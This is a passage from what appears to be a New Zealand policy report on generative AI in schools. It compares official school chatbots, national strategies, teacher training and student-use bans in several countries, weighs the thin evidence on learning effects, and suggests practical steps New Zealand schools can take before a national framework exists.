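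NZQA already uses AI for some marking. According to PPTA minutes, it told the union's committee in April 2026 that people were still involved in 36 percent of the marking for NCEA's literacy and numeracy requirement, and that it wanted to keep that share about the same.

The replacement of NCEA also affects recommendation 5. According to a Ministry update in the same minutes, students who were in Year 10 in 2026 will be the last to take NCEA. They should reach Year 13 in 2029, so any improvement to the NCEA rules on AI would last about three school years. It would arguably be more useful to design the new qualification with AI in mind, for example by having students write more of their assessed work under supervision. There was still time to do this, since an expert inquiry panel said in September that some policy decisions on the new qualification were yet to be made, according to a release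 listed by Scoop.

Some technical help with supervision may arrive sooner. In April, NZQA was piloting screen recording to see what else students have open during a digital assessment. It was also looking for a secure online space for internal assessments, which was "slow-moving work", according to the minutes. A secure space could help more than an AI detector because teachers could see students writing their essays instead of guessing afterwards who wrote them.

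### Governments that supply their own chatbot

Two Australian states have gone beyond studying feasibility and provide AI tools to schools. New South Wales offers NSWEduChat, a free tool that keeps data in Australia and filters what students can see. Teachers are responsible for checking what it produces, and its student modes are designed to prompt thinking instead of giving direct answers. Queensland's tool, Corella, was being rolled out to teachers and school leaders in 2026, and students in Years 7 to 12 can use it if their parents consent. ERO lists studying, checking work, researching and summarising among the ways students can use Corella.

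Privacy alone is a good reason to give schools a single state tool. Each New Zealand school now has to work out for itself which products will protect its students' data, and a state tool would spare about 2,500 schools from repeating that work. It would also be free, so students whose parents can't pay for a better chatbot would have the same one as everyone else.

The tool's design may also affect learning. In the experiment in Türkiye, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm that an ordinary one caused. A government that runs its own tool can make hints the default for every student, which an individual teacher can't do with ChatGPT.

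But students can choose not to use the official chatbot. A Year 10 student who asks it for an essay and gets a question back can open another chatbot on her phone. In the Tennessee trial, students seldom used a tutor that withheld answers, even during sessions set aside for practice. An official tool might therefore attract mostly students who wanted to do the work anyway, and make little difference to the ones teachers worry about.

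The effects of some of Corella's uses also depend heavily on how students approach them. Summarising a text, for example, can be the skill a student is supposed to be practising.

ERO doesn't report any results for students' learning from either tool. Recommendation 9 asks New Zealand to "explore the feasibility" of one, which is about as much as the evidence supports. New South Wales and Queensland could help by publishing what their students ask the tools for. If most students ask for finished answers, the privacy benefits would remain, but the educational case would look much weaker.

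### National strategies and teacher training

Singapore treats AI as part of its long-term plan for technology in schools, the EdTech Masterplan 2030. ERO reports that Singapore's national online learning platform includes an assistant that corrects students' spelling and punctuation straight away, so that teachers can focus on harder problems. Singapore has also set out the digital skills it expects students to have.

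The assistant is a good example of a narrow tool. It corrects a student's writing while she still remembers what she meant, but she has to think of her argument and write it herself. A general chatbot can correct her commas and also write the rest of the essay. The assistant would be a poor choice for a spelling lesson, but a teacher can easily see that.

Singapore's students did extremely well in international tests long before chatbots existed, so their future results won't be a simple measure of whether its AI strategy works. New Zealand would also find the strategy hard to copy quickly, because Singapore runs its schools far more centrally, while New Zealand's school boards set their own policies.

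The United Kingdom published a plan for generative AI in education in 2025, with a four-part training package for teachers. Its Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, also funds Oak National Academy, whose AI tool Aila helps teachers plan lessons. Oak is running a randomised trial in 86 primary schools to measure whether Aila reduces planning time without lowering lesson quality. ERO expected a review of the tool by the end of 2026.

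That would be a useful check on what teachers told ERO about saving time on planning, because teachers can misjudge how much time they save and a randomised trial is a much better way to measure it. But Aila is a tool for teachers, so even a good result wouldn't show whether AI helps or harms students' thinking.

Most British teenagers were already using AI by the time the plan appeared. According to figures ERO cites, the share of 13- to 18-year-olds who used it rose from 37 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of 9,408 teachers in English state schools, 76 percent used AI for their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

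A national plan also hasn't made schools feel they have clear rules. In September 2026 a committee of MPs heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Two weeks later, in Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026), the committee's chair said schools "urgently need" a framework. The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* asks the department for a "clear, system-wide AI action plan" and a free AI teaching assistant for every school. These complaints come from a country that ERO presents as having a national approach, yet they are much the same as those New Zealand school leaders made to ERO.

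In November a minister, Paul Waugh, said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He was answering a Conservative question in Parliament about potential harm. His answer did not ban them, and he may have meant general chatbots rather than tools made for schools. But head teachers who had spent the year training staff under the 2025 plan could reasonably be unsure what the policy was.

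China announced a national AI literacy framework on 30 November 2026, in response to concerns similar to ERO's. An official said that goals for AI literacy were unclear and that teachers lacked guidance, according to *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The framework has 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking. It is meant both to encourage independent thinking and to produce talent that will help make China a leading country in science and technology. New Zealand's framework would face a milder version of this tension, between the priorities of the unions and those of the technology industry.

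### Restricting students' use

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, through Grade 8, when students are 13 or 14. Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, including those in high school. Both policies apply only to students' use, so they don't stop teachers from planning lessons with AI.

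A rule like New York's would cover New Zealand children up to about Year 9. That fits the argument in *Welcome to the Machine*, an earlier New Zealand Initiative report on AI, that students should learn to do a task themselves before they let AI do it. But the rule would leave out most secondary students, whose teachers are the most worried about critical thinking. The Los Angeles rule would cover them, but would also stop a 17-year-old from using a chatbot to practise for an exam.

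Unlike the other policies governments have tried, bans are easy for everyone to understand. Under a ban, a student doesn't have to work out whether asking for an outline counts as brainstorming. A ban also protects class time for unaided practice, where much of the learning happens because of the effort involved.

A ban on AI would be weakest for homework, because teachers can't see who wrote an essay at home. New Zealand's existing ban on phones at school is easier to enforce, since a teacher can see a phone on a desk. Teachers already catch few of the students who misuse AI, and a ban wouldn't help them catch more. It might still deter some students, because most think they would be caught. But it would also give students a reason to hide their AI use from teachers, who could no longer talk about it as openly.

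A complete ban would also rule out a kind of use that has had some of the better results, such as the teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone. A district could exempt such lessons, but each exemption would complicate the rule.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a campaign toolkit from a union of 117,000 American educators, calls for public schools and colleges to do without AI until people fully understand what harm it could do. The union fears that students will have fewer chances to think independently, and that companies will collect their data. The toolkit includes draft resolutions that local school committees could adopt to stop students using AI, and contract language to protect teachers' jobs.

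The Massachusetts Teachers Association is right that schools have often bought technology on weak evidence, but nobody fully understands the effects of textbooks or homework either. A ban that ends only when a technology's effects are fully understood could last indefinitely. A better condition would be a result that a study could show, such as students who used a tool for a year reasoning at least as well without it as students who hadn't used it. The union also has an interest in the outcome, as it says openly, because some of its concern is about teachers' work and not students' learning.

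It is too early to know what the bans have done, since they were only a few months old in December. New York's ban could eventually produce some useful evidence because it stops at a particular grade. Researchers could check whether students' work without AI improves in Grade 8 compared with Grade 9, and whether the same happens in cities without a ban. They would also need to measure whether the ban reduced students' AI use, because the result would be informative only if it did.

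### Why people draw different conclusions from the same studies

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published another large review, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, in January 2026. It concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow the benefits. The PPTA committee's minutes link to the review and describe it as an early study showing that "potential harm may outweigh benefits".

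Brookings consulted more than 500 students, parents, teachers and experts in 50 countries, and reviewed over 400 studies. The consultations provided new evidence, but only of perceived effects, and so have the same limit as ERO's survey. Teachers in different countries may share a fear that AI weakens thinking because it does, or because they have read the same news coverage.

The number of studies also makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, because few studies of AI in education can test cause and effect, as the Stanford review found. Brookings reached its verdict before many of the studies that can were published, including the large 2026 trials in Sierra Leone and at 19 universities, which found gains. Its verdict on the balance of risks may still be right, because it covers privacy, relationships and wellbeing as well as test scores, and a maths trial provides little evidence about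 the first three.

Most people in this debate are interpreting a fairly small set of existing studies. Johnston and the Stanford reviewers both rely on other people's research, though the reviewers are more systematic. ERO and the National Education Union collected new data, but on opinions and reported use. The Massachusetts union bases its toolkit more on principle than on data. Of the government programmes described here, only England's Aila has a randomised trial, which is about teachers' planning.

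Because the evidence is thin, much of the disagreement is about what schools should do until there is better evidence. The Massachusetts union would keep AI out of schools until someone shows that it is safe. The Tony Blair Institute would spread good tools now and fix problems along the way. ERO takes a middle position and wants schools to manage a technology that students already have.

Schools can reasonably require more evidence for some decisions than for others. Giving nine-year-olds a chatbot is optional, and children can lose practice that is hard to replace, so a school should have good evidence before it starts. Telling a Year 12 class which uses of AI are acceptable for homework is much less risky, and delaying it does some harm because students will use AI anyway.

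### What a school can do without waiting

Schools have good reason to start before a framework is in place. Three-quarters of parents and whānau and about half of students told ERO they wanted support to use AI appropriately for schoolwork, but only a third of leaders said their school explicitly teaches students how to use it for learning.

Schools that want to teach about AI can use Day of AI, a free programme for Years 5 to 10 that began at MIT and launched across New Zealand in March 2026. It covers what AI is, how machines learn, how people create things with AI, and ethics. Students get short, structured lessons while schools work out whether they are ready to use AI routinely. In a 2025 pilot, the share of secondary students who felt confident rose from 50 to 82 percent, according to the programme's leader, Susana Tomaz, who presented the results to the PPTA committee.

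NZCER assessed the pilot independently, which is reassuring, but confidence is a doubtful goal when students already find chatbots easy to use. Tomaz also reported that students became better at recognising bias, mistakes and risks. These skills are closer to critical thinking and worth testing directly, for instance by giving students an AI answer with three errors before and after the lessons.

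Teachers can also get help from one another. More than 600 people have joined the AI in Education Community of Practice, a group of New Zealand educators and experts who share advice on using AI safely and redesigning assessments. A principal in a small school, who may not have a senior teacher to spare as an "AI champion", could adapt a policy from a similar school in the group.

A teacher can decide which skill a task should teach and keep AI out of that part. If a Year 9 class is learning to build an argument, students could write their claims and evidence by hand in class, then use AI at home to correct the spelling. The teacher could compare each student's handwritten reasoning with the finished essay and ask the student to explain any differences, which would also give the student some practice in critical thinking.

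Parents need to know the rule too, since students do much of the work at home and most parents don't realise their child uses AI for it. A short note with the assignment would be enough to explain that students may use AI to fix their spelling but the argument has to be their own.
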